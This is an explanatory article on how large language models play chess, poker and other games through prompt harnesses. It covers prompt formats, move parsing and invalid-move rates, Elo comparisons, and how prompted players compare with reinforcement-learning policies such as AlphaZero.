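# Large language models as game players: prompting, invalid moves, and how they compare with policies trained by reinforcement learning

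## What does it mean for a language model to play a game?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It can play chess and poker even though no part of it was designed for either game. A program describes the position in words or symbols, the model writes a reply, and the program searches the reply for a move.

Researchers have used games to test computers since the 1950s, mostly with programs built for a single game. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Interest in general language models as players is more recent. In August 2025 Google and its data-science site Kaggle opened Game Arena, a public platform on which such models play each other. Google's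 announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, stated that the specialised programs of the time "would beat every frontier model without a doubt".

Comparing these two kinds of player requires terms that apply to both. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, has such terms, and a very small game is enough to explain them.

### The parts of a game

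Kuhn poker uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player checks or bets a chip. After a bet, the opponent either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player may also check or bet. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

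The state is the full situation, which includes who holds which card and what both players have done so far. The observation is the part of the state that the player to move can see, which here is their own card and the betting. The legal actions are the moves that the rules allow at that point. A player can check or bet at the start, and call or fold after a bet. The reward is what the player has gained or lost at the end, here one or two chips. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation the player can face. For example, a policy for the first move could be to always bet with the king, never bet with the queen, and bet one time in three with the jack. A random player, which picks uniformly among the legal moves, bets half the time whatever its card.

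Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) formalize this in *OpenSpiel*, the paper on DeepMind's software library of games. A history is the complete sequence of actions, including the deal, which they assign to a special player named "chance" with a fixed policy. They group the histories that the player to move cannot tell apart, and call each group, rather than the full situation, a "state". A first player with the queen faces a group of two histories, since the opponent may hold the jack or the king.

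If every group contains exactly one history, the game has perfect information. Chess and Go are such games, and they involve no chance. Backgammon also has perfect information, but its dice add chance. Kuhn poker has both chance and hidden information. Rock-paper-scissors involves no chance, but it has hidden information because each player chooses before seeing the other's choice.

The distinction changes what good play looks like. In any chess position some move is at least as good as all the others, so a perfect player never needs to randomise. In Kuhn poker, if a player bets only with the king, the opponent will soon stop calling. Occasionally betting with the jack gives the opponent a reason to call, so the player can win more with the king. Chance also makes skill harder to see. Kelly (2026) notes that poker models must overcome "the luck of the deal" in *Advancing AI benchmarking with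 Game Arena*, which announced the addition of poker and the social deduction game Werewolf to the platform.

A player of a perfect-information game can still receive incomplete information about its state. FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), the usual one-line notation for a chess position, records the pieces, the side to move and the castling rights, but not the earlier positions. A player that sees only this line cannot know that a move will repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had this problem with the chess network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* and had to add a separate check for repetition.

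### A language model with a harness is a policy

Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), rather than a move in the game. The software running the model samples a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, so the model defines a probability distribution over replies.

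The harness does the rest. In Google DeepMind's *Game Arena* software, the OpenSpiel library keeps the state, and the harness writes a prompt from it and sends the prompt to the model. A parser then extracts a move from the reply and matches it against the legal moves, after which OpenSpiel applies it to the game. The probability that this combination plays action *a* after observation *o* is

π(a | o) = Σ P(r | prompt for o), summed over all replies r that the harness reads as a.

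"Bet", "I'll bet." and three paragraphs of reasoning that end in "bet" all count towards the same action. A prompted player (a general model that plays from a description of the game without having been trained specifically to play it) is therefore a policy in the same sense as AlphaZero.

The one difference is that the probabilities of the legal actions need not add up to one. If a model opens a hand of Kuhn poker with a bet 70% of the time, a check 25% and a call 5%, the calls are invalid moves because there is no bet to call. The policy is incomplete until someone decides what happens after an invalid move, such as another attempt, a lost game, or a move that the harness makes for the model.

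It also follows that the model and the harness together determine the policy. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, play 30 games against a random player. It scored 73.3% when it had to request the board and the legal moves by command, and 96.7% when the harness printed both in the prompt. A published chess score for o4-mini is therefore a score for the model with a particular harness.

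### How a trained policy is made

AlphaZero is the standard example of a trained policy, a network trained for one game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a number that estimates the result of the game. Both outputs are useless at first because the network starts with random parameters.

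Improvement comes from self-play combined with search. Before each training move the program runs 800 simulations. Each one walks down the tree of possible continuations, preferring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom visited. The share of visits each move receives is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. The program draws its move from those shares, plays the game out against itself and records the result *z* as −1, 0 or +1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

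l = (z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the network's estimate *v* towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities *p* towards the visit shares *q*, so that the network learns to predict the search's output without searching. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The improved network then guides the next round of search, and the cycle repeats. Training for chess took 44 million games and nine hours on several thousand specialised chips. The trained system then played a 100-game match at one minute a move against Stockfish, the reigning computer champion at the time, and lost no games.

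Silver and colleagues used the same method for three different games but trained a separate network for each, so the chess network cannot play Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, calls it surprising that one architecture could master all three. Poker needs another approach because hidden cards rule out a plain search from the current position. A common one is counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly plays the game against itself, tallies how much better each alternative would have done at each decision, and shifts probability towards the alternatives with the largest tallies.

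Such a system cannot make an illegal move because the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to one. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 outputs, one for each of 73 ways of moving from each of 64 squares, and only about 30 of them are legal in a typical position. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) gives an example with three actions, each starting with a probability of one third. When a mask forbids the last action, the probabilities become one half, one half and zero.

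Methods that train the move probabilities directly from rewards use the same technique, usually by replacing the raw score of a forbidden action with a large negative number. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that this also removes the forbidden action's score from the learning step, so none of the training goes toward discouraging that action.

A masked policy also cannot make formatting errors, because its output is a list of numbers in fixed positions, with no text to misread. But this doesn't mean the network knows the rules. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a perfect copy of them, and ordinary code applies the mask. A masked policy's invalid-move rate is zero because of the interface, not the training.

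### What counts as tool-free play

Many language models can now run code or call other programs. Such a model could run a chess engine and copy its moves, but the score would then measure the engine's skill. In tool-free play, the model may read the game state and the legal moves and write out as much reasoning as the limits allow, but no engine, solver or code chooses its moves.

Some features that look like tools are permitted. The harness of Kolasani and colleagues offers three commands, which show the board, list the legal moves and make a move. The first two are part of the interface because they return only facts fixed by the position and the rules, with no hint about which move is good. Kaggle's chess tournament of August 2025 was stricter. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025), models could not use third-party tools such as Stockfish and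 were not given a list of legal moves. A model that attempted an illegal move had three retries and forfeited the game if they all failed. Both set-ups are tool-free, but Kaggle's also tests whether the model can work out which moves are legal.

The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues tended to play indecisively in won positions, where several moves looked equally winning. When its five best moves all showed a winning chance above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. This hardly matters for their question, which was how much of an engine's judgement a network can learn without searching. But even this small amount of help means those games would not count as tool-free under the definition above.

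AlphaZero's search is part of the player, but it makes the comparison with a prompted language model lopsided. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second using an exact copy of the rules, while a prompted player without code has to look ahead and keep track of the pieces in its own text. Any comparison should state whether the trained policy used search.

### Measuring strength

The easiest test is a game against an opponent that moves at random. Kolasani and colleagues started with it to find out whether a model could finish a game at all. They counted a draw as half a win, so 50% means an even record. A score near 50% can mislead. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 48% over 30 games by winning one, losing two and drawing 27, which reflects an inability to deliver checkmate more than an even contest. The measure also does little to distinguish the strongest models,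 because several of them win nearly every game.

Thirty games is a small sample. Researchers usually express the uncertainty in a score as a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that it would contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For two equal players and no draws, the interval after 30 games extends about 18 percentage points either side of the score. Halving that margin takes four times as many games.

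Poker results are measured in BB/100, the number of big blinds won per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. For scale, someone who folds every hand of a two-player game against an opponent who always raises loses 75 BB/100. The luck of the deal makes confidence intervals wide. If results over 100 hands have a standard deviation of 100 big blinds, the 95% interval after 10,000 hands still extends about 20 BB/100 either side of the average. Results also depend on the opponents, since a mediocre player wins heavily at a table of bad ones. Exploitability avoids that dependence by measuring how much a perfect counter-strategy would win against a policy.

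For chess the common scale is Elo. A player rated A has, against a player rated B, the expected score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

again with draws as half. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. To see what search is worth, take the ratings that Ruoss and colleagues obtained for two versions of AlphaZero in one tournament: 1777 for the network that proposes moves, playing alone, and 2470 for the program with 400 simulations a move. By the formula the version with search should score about 98% against the one without.

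To rate a language model, Kolasani and colleagues played it against the engine Dragon 1 at fixed levels, whose ratings the engine's makers had estimated from games on chess.com. They then solved for the rating at which the model's expected total score equals its actual score. The random player's rating was −122, which is valid because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. With thirty games between equal players, the confidence interval for a rating is roughly 124 points either way, about the gap between one engine level and the next.

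### Why Elo ratings from different pools do not compare

In the Elo system, a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. If eight language models play only each other, adding 1,000 points to every rating leaves the expected scores unchanged, so the results fit equally well whether the best model is rated 600 or 1,600. To place the group on a human or engine scale, some of the models must play opponents already rated on that scale.

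OpenAI's o3 has received very different chess ratings. Kolasani and colleagues rated it about 758 at its low reasoning setting. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives it an estimated human rating of 1686 from the Kaggle games of August 2025. If both ratings were on the same scale, the higher-rated o3 would be expected to score more than 99% against the lower-rated one. The ratings were produced with different harnesses, reasoning settings and anchors, and nobody can tell from the ratings alone how much each contributes to the gap.

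Even on a single website, a player's rating can depend on whether its opponents are humans or bots. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots on the chess site Lichess. They suggest that humans resign lost positions that bots would play on, that the two groups rarely play each other and so their ratings may no longer be on the same scale, and that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely.

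Shared opponents make some comparisons possible. Dragon's levels refer to chess.com ratings, so o3's 758 can fairly be compared with the average chess.com member's 611, within the accuracy of the engine's estimated ratings. The comparison doesn't extend to Lichess ratings, or to the 3000 that Chessdom gives as the minimum for entering the Top Chess Engine Championship.

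## How is a game put into a prompt, and how is a move read out of the reply?

A chess game begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bb5+. White's bishop on b5 attacks the black king on e8, because Black's last move moved the pawn off d7 and opened the diagonal. Black has only six legal replies. Five block the check (c6, Nc6, Nd7, Bd7 and Qd7), and the sixth, Ke7, moves the king off the diagonal. Nf6, a reasonable move in many similar positions, is illegal here because it leaves the king in check.

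### One turn, step by step

The harness keeps the position in a chess library and writes it out, usually in FEN:

`rnbqkbnr/ppp2ppp/3p4/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 1 3`

The eight groups separated by slashes are the rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Capitals are White's pieces and small letters are Black's. A digit is a number of empty squares, so "ppp2ppp" means three pawns, two empty squares and three more pawns. The remaining fields give the side to move, the castling rights, any square open to an en passant capture, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number.

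Next, the harness puts this line into a template. The chess template in Google DeepMind's Game Arena, shortened and reworded, looks like this for our position:

```
Game: chess. Position (FEN): rnbqkbnr/ppp2ppp/3p4/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 1 3
Moves up to now: 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bb5+
You have Black and must move.
Look for the best move available. Only legal moves count.
Think first. Then close with "Final Answer: X", where X is the move in SAN.
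```

SAN (standard algebraic notation) is the notation of chess books, in which Nd7 means that a knight goes to d7.

Suppose the model writes three paragraphs about the check and ends with "Final Answer: c6". The parser finds the marker and takes only the text after it. It also accepts small errors, such as a missing check sign. Because "c6" omits the pawn's starting square, the harness compares it with the legal moves in the current position and finds that only the pawn move from c7 matches. It then applies that move, which gives a new FEN with White to move.

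Suppose the reply ends with "Final Answer: Nf6". The parser can read this, and a knight on g8 can reach f6, but the legality check rejects the move because the bishop on b5 would still attack the king. Google DeepMind often saw this kind of illegal move, where a model in check proposes a move that ignores the check. A reply that trails off with "I would like to develop my kingside knight" is a parsing failure, because the harness has no move to test for legality.

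The line between the two depends on the parser. A more lenient parser could search the whole reply for anything that resembles a move. But a model that reasons well about this position will probably mention Nf6 to rule it out, and the parser might play it. Requiring the marker avoids that problem, but replies without it fail.

### The same position in two other harnesses

The opening prompt of Kolasani and colleagues gives the model a role (a professional chess player), a colour and the names of three commands, but no board. If the model writes `get_current_board`, the harness returns a board drawn in Unicode chess symbols. If it writes `get_legal_moves`, the harness returns a list such as c7c6, b8c6, b8d7, c8d7, d8d7 and e8e7. These moves are in UCI notation, the format used by chess engines, which gives the starting square and then the destination. The turn ends when the model writes a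 move command such as `make_move c7c6`. The commands resemble the function calls of commercial AI services, but they are plain text that the harness finds by string matching.

A model can use up to ten exchanges to settle on a move, and it starts the next turn without a record of earlier moves. Kolasani and colleagues left out the history because a chess engine can find the best move from the position alone. In early trials, including the history had also bloated the prompt and made some models worse at following instructions. They offered the legal moves because many models could hardly play without them and would have clustered at the bottom of the ranking.

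The Unicode board leaves out castling rights and en passant, but the error message after an illegal move includes the full FEN. As a result, a model that tries an illegal move receives a more complete description of the position than one that requests the board.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) asks the model for a move in four ways, most of them named after terms from online chess. In Bullet, the model sees the FEN and must reply with only a move, and the harness rejects any reply that contains reasoning. Blitz also provides the FEN but lets the model reason first. Standard uses the Blitz prompt for reasoning models, which have been trained to reason at length before answering. In Blindfold, the model sees no board and has to work out where the pieces are from a conversation in which the two sides' moves alternate.

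In every mode, the harness can include the legal moves in the prompt or leave them out. The model puts its move between two answer tags, and the parser tries to read it as UCI notation and then as SAN, so it accepts both "c7c6" and "c6". Replies are limited to 4,096 tokens, or 16,384 for reasoning models, and a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning has produced no move.

### Writing down the board

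FEN is compact, but a reader has to expand the digits before the open diagonal appears. A drawn board shows it directly:

```
r n b q k b n r
p p p . . p p p
. . . p . . . .
. B . . p . . .
. . . . P . . .
. . . . . N . .
P P P P . P P P
R N B Q K . . R
```

A person can easily see that nothing stands between the B and the k, but a language model receives the drawing as one long sequence of tokens, in which neighbouring squares on a diagonal are more than a dozen characters apart. A harness could also describe the position in prose ("White has a bishop on b5") or in JSON, a structured data format that would list each square with its piece. With either format, the model wouldn't have to count characters to work out where the pieces are, but the prompt would be longer.

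The list of moves also describes the position, since playing through it produces the same board. Game Arena sends it along with the FEN because some models available when the platform started read FEN unreliably but handled move lists well.

Liu and colleagues' results fit that observation. They gave models the same 1,000 positions in different formats, without listing the legal moves. Four models with no separate reasoning phase (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025) found a legal move more often when the moves were presented as a conversation than when the position was given as a FEN. Qwen3-235B did so 75.3% of the time from the conversation and 64.2% from the FEN. All four reasoning models in the comparison did better with the FEN, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82.5% with it to 44.6% without it.

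A plausible explanation for the first group is that the web contains many game records, so continuing one is a familiar task. After reading the replies, Liu and colleagues thought instead that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B were mostly guessing from the last move. DeepSeek-R1 tried to rebuild the board, which is hard when the conversation has run for dozens of turns.

### History, rules and legal moves

ChessArena's harness adds the last ten moves because, without them, games often ended in a draw by fivefold repetition. In our position, the history can also show the most important fact, that the king is under attack. A model in Game Arena can read this from the plus sign in "3. Bb5+", which means check. The same move in UCI is f1b5, which has no such sign.

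The chess prompts of Game Arena and LLM CHESS leave out the rules and rely on what the model already knows. ChessArena's prompt has a line on how each piece moves, but these reminders omit check, castling and en passant. A move such as Nf6 can therefore fit the line about knights and still be illegal because it leaves the king in check.

A list of legal moves gives the model more help than the rules can. The model no longer needs to work out that Nf6 is impossible, and a list of only six moves is a hint that the position is unusual. Whether the list leads to better moves depends on the model. Liu and colleagues measured how often models chose one of the chess engine Stockfish's top three moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing in Blitz mode, did so in 18.2% of positions without the list and 26.1% with it. A strong model seems to gain little from the list. OpenAI's o3, in Standard mode, chose a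 top-three move in 62.0% of positions without it and 58.7% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

### The objective and the room to reason

Game Arena's chess prompt includes the instruction "Play your strongest move" because, according to Google DeepMind, a model could otherwise take the task to be a friendly or entertaining game. ChessArena's prompt goes further, with instructions to press an advantage, aim for a quick checkmate and, in a lost position, try everything to force a draw. The opening prompt of LLM CHESS doesn't mention winning. It casts the model as a professional player, which probably implies that goal, but Kolasani and colleagues didn't test whether an explicit instruction would change the scores.

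The order of reasoning and answer matters because a model writes from left to right, so nothing written after the move can change it. Liu and colleagues' Bullet and Blitz modes show how much reasoning helps models that have no separate phase for it. With the legal moves in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked one of Stockfish's top three moves in 16.1% of positions in Bullet and 26.7% in Blitz. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 22.5% to 26.1%, and GPT-4.1 from 25.0% to 25.9%, so the benefit ranged from large to almost nothing. Choosing uniformly at random scored 14.8%.

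Asking a model to "reason step by step" also gives researchers written reasoning to read. The request matters less for reasoning models, which already think before the visible reply. LLM CHESS simply ends its prompt with an instruction to respond with the action.

The harness also sets the starting position. When Google DeepMind's models played from the standard position, they overwhelmingly chose the Sicilian Defence, so the games varied little. The platform therefore runs a second chess benchmark, which starts each game from one of 20 popular openings.

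### Prompts for games with hidden information

A chess prompt can give the full state of the game, but a poker prompt must leave out the opponent's cards and give only what the player can observe. Game Arena's poker prompt follows the format of hand histories from the PokerStars website, which players have posted online for years and models have probably seen often. It lists the seats and chips, the player's own two cards, the shared cards and every bet so far, in lines such as "raises 4 to 6".

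The harness groups the hands into episodes of 100 and keeps all earlier hands of the episode in the prompt, so that the model can study its opponent. After each hand it reveals both players' cards, even if one of them folded, which is more information than human players usually get. The published example also labels the seats with the models' names, so a player can see that it faces Claude Sonnet 4.5. To reduce the effect of luck, the harness plays each series of 100 deals twice, with the seats and cards swapped.

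The poker instructions contain more advice than those for chess. Google DeepMind, which wrote them with professional poker players, instructs the model to maximise its expected winnings, start from play that no opponent can exploit, and depart from it when the opponent shows a weakness. The model should also explain its play in poker terms such as pot odds, the amount needed to call compared with the size of the pot. Without a stated objective, a model might reasonably play safe to protect its chips. But the advice also means that Game Arena's poker scores measure how well models play with some coaching.

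The poker prompt doesn't list the legal actions, and a full list would be unwieldy. With 200 chips, blinds of 1 and 2, and bets in whole chips, the first player can fold, call or raise to any total from 4 to 200, which makes 199 legal actions. A harness could give the range of legal raises instead.

Werewolf requires even more bookkeeping. Each of the eight players has a secret role. Two are werewolves, who eliminate someone each night, and the other six try to vote them out by day. Among those six, the seer can learn a player's role each night, and the doctor can protect someone. The harness records every event and who may know about it, and shows each player only the events they may know about. A prompt contains the rules, the player's role, what the player currently knows, a log of past events with the model's own earlier reasoning, and the current task, such as casting a vote. If the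 log grows too long for the model, the harness keeps only the latest 75%.

In Werewolf, the prompt gives the model the objective of helping its team win, because a villager may need to sacrifice itself to expose a werewolf, and a model trying to survive would not do so. The model replies with a JSON object that has one field for private reasoning and another for the public message, vote or ability. A parser that mixes up the reasoning and the answer in a chess log does no harm, but the same mistake in Werewolf could reveal to every player who the werewolves are.

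### Prompts that carry past rewards

The poker prompt lets a model learn about its opponent within an episode. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *PARL*, extended the idea to learning the game itself. They kept the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed and let the prompt grow:

prompt = T ⊕ h₀ ⊕ h₁ ⊕ … ⊕ hₙ, with hₜ = (sₜ, aₜ, rₜ).

Here ⊕ means joining texts. T is the task description, which gives the goal, the possible actions, the meaning of the observations and the rewards. Each h records the state, action and reward for one step. In blackjack, one h might record that the player held 20 against the dealer's 10, chose action 0 (stick) and received a reward of 1.

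The model first plays 100 practice games, and the harness adds each one to the prompt. This practice record then stays fixed. During each later game, the harness adds that game's steps to the prompt and removes them when the game ends. The model is still a prompted player because no training has changed the network, but it has had practice that the players in Game Arena's chess matches have not.

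The states in these games often come as bare numbers. In Taxi, a small grid game in which the player must collect and deliver a passenger, a single integer encodes everything:

state = ((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination.

One of the published prompts starts with state 201. Since 201 is 50 × 4 + 1, the destination is number 1, Green. Since 50 is 10 × 5 + 0, the passenger is waiting at number 0, Red. Since 10 is 2 × 5 + 0, the taxi is in row 2, column 0 (counting from zero), two squares below Red, which is in the top left corner. In the log, GPT-4o drove right, to state 221, and tried twice to pick up a passenger who wasn't there, losing 10 points each time.

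Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger therefore also wrote short scripts that turn the number into a sentence saying where the taxi, the passenger and the destination are. The scripts don't choose moves, so the model still plays without tools. It learned faster with the scripts in all three games.

### Formats for the action

Game Arena's chess harness, LLM CHESS and ChessArena all read moves from free text, using a marker, a command word or tags to locate the move. This works with any model and lets the model reason in its reply. The disadvantage is that the model can write anything, including an invalid move.

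Numbered options make the reply simpler. The harness lists the six moves as 1 to 6, and the model replies "1" for c6. PARL's prompts do this with 0 for stick and 1 for hit. Numbering avoids notation errors, but the harness needs a complete list of the options, and a parser can read some other digit in the reply as the choice. A model may also pick an option because of its position in the list, so shuffling the order is worthwhile.

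A JSON schema restricts the form of the reply by specifying which fields the object must have and what each may contain. If the schema only requires a text field called "move", the illegal move Nf6 fits it as well as the legal move c6 does. To exclude Nf6, the harness has to list the six legal moves in the schema and update the list every turn. Function calls are similar. The model names a function, such as one that makes a move, and fills in its arguments, and the AI service returns the call separately from the ordinary text. The harness no longer has to search the prose for the move, but it still has to check that the move is legal.

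Some services enforce a schema through constrained decoding: before the model picks each token, the software removes every token that could not continue an allowed string. This resembles the masks of trained policies, but the results can differ. Suppose a model would play Nf6 and c6 with a probability of 40% each, Bd7 with 10%, and Nc6 and Nd7 with 5% each. A mask over whole moves deletes Nf6 and scales up the rest, which gives

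c6 67%, Bd7 17%, Nc6 8%, Nd7 8%.

Constrained decoding goes token by token. If "N" is a token of its own, the model still picks it half the time, because two legal moves begin with it. Only then does the software rule out "f6", and the model has to choose between the other two squares. The result is

c6 40%, Bd7 10%, Nc6 25%, Nd7 25%.

Both methods guarantee a legal move. But under constrained decoding, half of the games continue with a knight move to which the model had assigned a low probability, because it had started generating a different move.

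A decision model avoids this by returning a probability for each option it receives. A harness can get the same from an ordinary language model if the service reveals token probabilities. It computes the probability of each of the six moves as a continuation of the prompt, then divides each by their total. There is no reply to parse, and the output has the same form as a trained policy's. However, the method needs a complete list of options, which is awkward for poker bets. It also fits poorly with reasoning, because the probabilities may differ greatly from one line of thought to another. To get the model's overall policy, the harness would have to average over many of them.

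A second language model can also be used to extract the move. Kolasani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini each propose a reply, and a model from the GPT-4.1 family merged the three into one. Against a random player, DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 32.3%, while the group scored 62.9% and finished every game. GPT-4.1-mini won no games when it filled all the roles itself, so the improvement probably comes from DeepSeek-R1 moves that the harness could not otherwise have used. The result depends on which model does the merging. When o4-mini merged the proposals at its low reasoning setting, it commented on their quality instead of giving an action.

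### How much the prompt changes the score

The two o4-mini scores mentioned earlier come from a larger set of tests, in which Kolasani and colleagues changed parts of their harness separately and played 30 games against a random player for each change. They tested two small reasoning models from the first half of 2025, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and OpenAI's o4-mini, both at the low reasoning setting.

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
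|---|---|---|
| Default: three commands, Unicode board, no history | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both in the prompt, one command left | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board drawn in plain letters | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board in FEN | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board in FEN, no access to legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
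| Earlier moves added, both in the prompt | 66.7% | 95.0% |
| Model plays White | 78.3% | 83.3% |

The model wins or draws most of these games, so its scores vary less than they would in an even match. Judging by the mix of results in longer runs of the default set-up, a difference between two rows is unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least about 11 points for Grok 3 Mini or 13 for o4-mini. The default scores in those longer runs were close to those in the table, at 58.7% over 52 games and 70.9% over 74.

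By that standard, the board format matters a great deal for o4-mini but not noticeably for Grok 3 Mini. Replacing the Unicode symbols with plain letters added 15 points to o4-mini's score, and FEN added almost 22, although the position was the same in each case. Because the effect differs between models, it is hard to recommend one format for all of them.

Printing the legal moves added 20 points for o4-mini, although it could have requested the same list at any time. The gain must come from how the list was provided, perhaps because a model sometimes fails to request information, or because the extra exchanges distract it. Grok 3 Mini also gained from printed information, but its gains are within the range of chance.

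The fair comparison for the row without legal moves is the other FEN row. Kolasani and colleagues had to use FEN when they removed the list of legal moves, because the Unicode board doesn't show castling rights. Between the two FEN rows, removing the list lowers o4-mini's result by about 8 points, which could be chance, and Grok 3 Mini's by almost 27, the largest drop in the table. o4-mini's result is higher without the list (86.7%) than in the default row (73.3%), but those two runs also differ in board format.

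Including the earlier moves in the prompt affects the quality of a model's moves more clearly than its results. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the model's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, according to Stockfish. With the earlier moves in the prompt, o4-mini's blunders fell from 11.2% of its moves to 1.6%, and Grok 3 Mini's from 9.1% to 3.5%. Yet o4-mini's score rose by only 3 points. Its opponent played at random, and a random player seldom takes advantage of a blunder. The history would probably have raised the score more against a stronger opponent.

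The difference between o4-mini's default score and its best score is equivalent to about 410 Elo points. The figure is rough, because one more draw in the better run would have lowered it by about 75 points.

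## How often do models give an unusable move, and why?

Published rates of invalid moves range from almost zero to more than half of all attempts. The spread partly reflects how well the models keep track of a chess position, but much of it comes from differences in the harness and in how invalid moves are counted.

### Kinds of invalid move

After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bb5+, Black is in check and has six legal replies. A model can fail to give one of them in several ways:

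| Kind | Example in this position | First guess at the cause |
|---|---|---|
| No readable move | Three paragraphs about the check and no final answer | Formatting |
| Wrong notation | "Nd7", when the harness accepts only "b8d7" | Formatting |
| Invented action | A command such as `get_best_move`, which the harness doesn't offer | Formatting |
| Illegal move | "Nf6", which leaves the king in check | Losing track of the position |
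| Loop | Requesting the board again and again without moving | Unclear |
| Timeout or exhausted budget | A reply that stops in the middle of the analysis | Unclear |

The guesses in the last column can be wrong. A model that can't find a way out of check may keep reasoning until it runs out of tokens, and the harness then records a parsing failure even though the underlying problem was finding a legal move. An apparent chess error may also be a notation slip, as when a model interprets the position correctly but writes b8d6 instead of b8d7.

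Some failures occur only because the test harness adds its own rules. For example, ChessArena's Bullet mode bans written reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 broke that ban in 3.4% of its attempts, the highest rate Liu and colleagues recorded.

Researchers can separate the causes by changing one part of the task at a time. If they supply the legal moves, the model no longer has to work them out, so the remaining errors are mostly about format or attention. If another model writes the final answer, format matters less. They can also ask the model questions about the position without asking for a move.

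The units differ too. LLM CHESS reports the share of games that end because of invalid replies, ChessArena reports the share of attempts that fail, and Game Arena reports the number of retries per game. A model that errs on 2% of its moves has only a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves without an error, so a small rate per move can be a large rate per game. ChessArena's rates include retries, and its harness allows five per turn, so a single difficult position can add six failures.

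### Failures when the legal moves are available

In LLM CHESS, Kolasani and colleagues found that invalid replies ended 71.9% of games for non-reasoning models and 24.4% for reasoning models, even though a model could request the legal moves at any time. A model lost in this way if it gave three unusable replies at one step of the exchange or used up its ten exchanges without moving. The models dated from 2023 to spring 2025 and played against an opponent that moved at random.

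Kolasani and colleagues say both averages cover the 44 models that scored above zero, but their results for individual models give averages of about 41% and 9% for that group. The published averages match those results only if another 35 models are included. These models, mostly small or old, scored zero because they lost every game through invalid replies.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Seven non-reasoning models, including GPT-4.5 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, never lost a game through invalid replies, but DeepSeek-V3, also non-reasoning, lost 96% of its games this way. Among reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini had no such losses, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 58% of its games this way and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 30%. The last two were strong models at the time, which suggests that they had more trouble with the commands than with chess.

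Across 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues recorded an average of 123 replies without a recognisable command and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. The replies without a command were typically long and missed the required format. Some of the illegal moves are harder to understand, because the model had just received the list of legal moves and still chose one that wasn't on it.

Loops accounted for 14% of the abnormal endings, and a few models were especially prone to them. Claude 3 Haiku reached the limit of ten exchanges in 27 of its 30 games. GPT-4.1 Mini lost 26% of its games to loops and only 4% to unusable replies. Putting the board and the legal moves in the prompt would remove most of these failures, because the model would no longer need to request them.

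Timeouts were mainly a problem for OpenAI's reasoning models at high reasoning effort. Against the two weakest levels of the Dragon engine, o4-mini exceeded the ten-minute limit in 14 of 63 games at its high setting, and in none of 73 games at the low and medium settings. When the limit was raised to an hour, four of six games still timed out. Kolasani and colleagues suspect that certain positions trigger a failure in the model, which would then cause the timeouts.

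The best evidence that formatting was the problem comes from the group experiments described earlier, in which another model wrote DeepSeek-R1's final action. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved with this kind of help. Alone, it finished 73.6% of its games and scored 41.9%, while its group finished every game and scored 78.9%. As with DeepSeek-R1, most of the improvement probably comes from moves that the model had already found but had not written in a usable form.

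### The puzzle of o3's parsing failures

In ChessArena, o3 was the highest-rated language model even though its answers often could not be parsed. When it played in Standard mode without a list of legal moves, it had a parsing failure in 51.1% of its attempts and made an illegal move in only 1.6%.

Liu and colleagues count a reply as a parsing error when the harness cannot extract a move because the reply departs from the required format. This would include a good move written outside the answer tags, or a reply that hits the token limit before reaching the tags, so we can't tell from the error rate alone what o3 did wrong.

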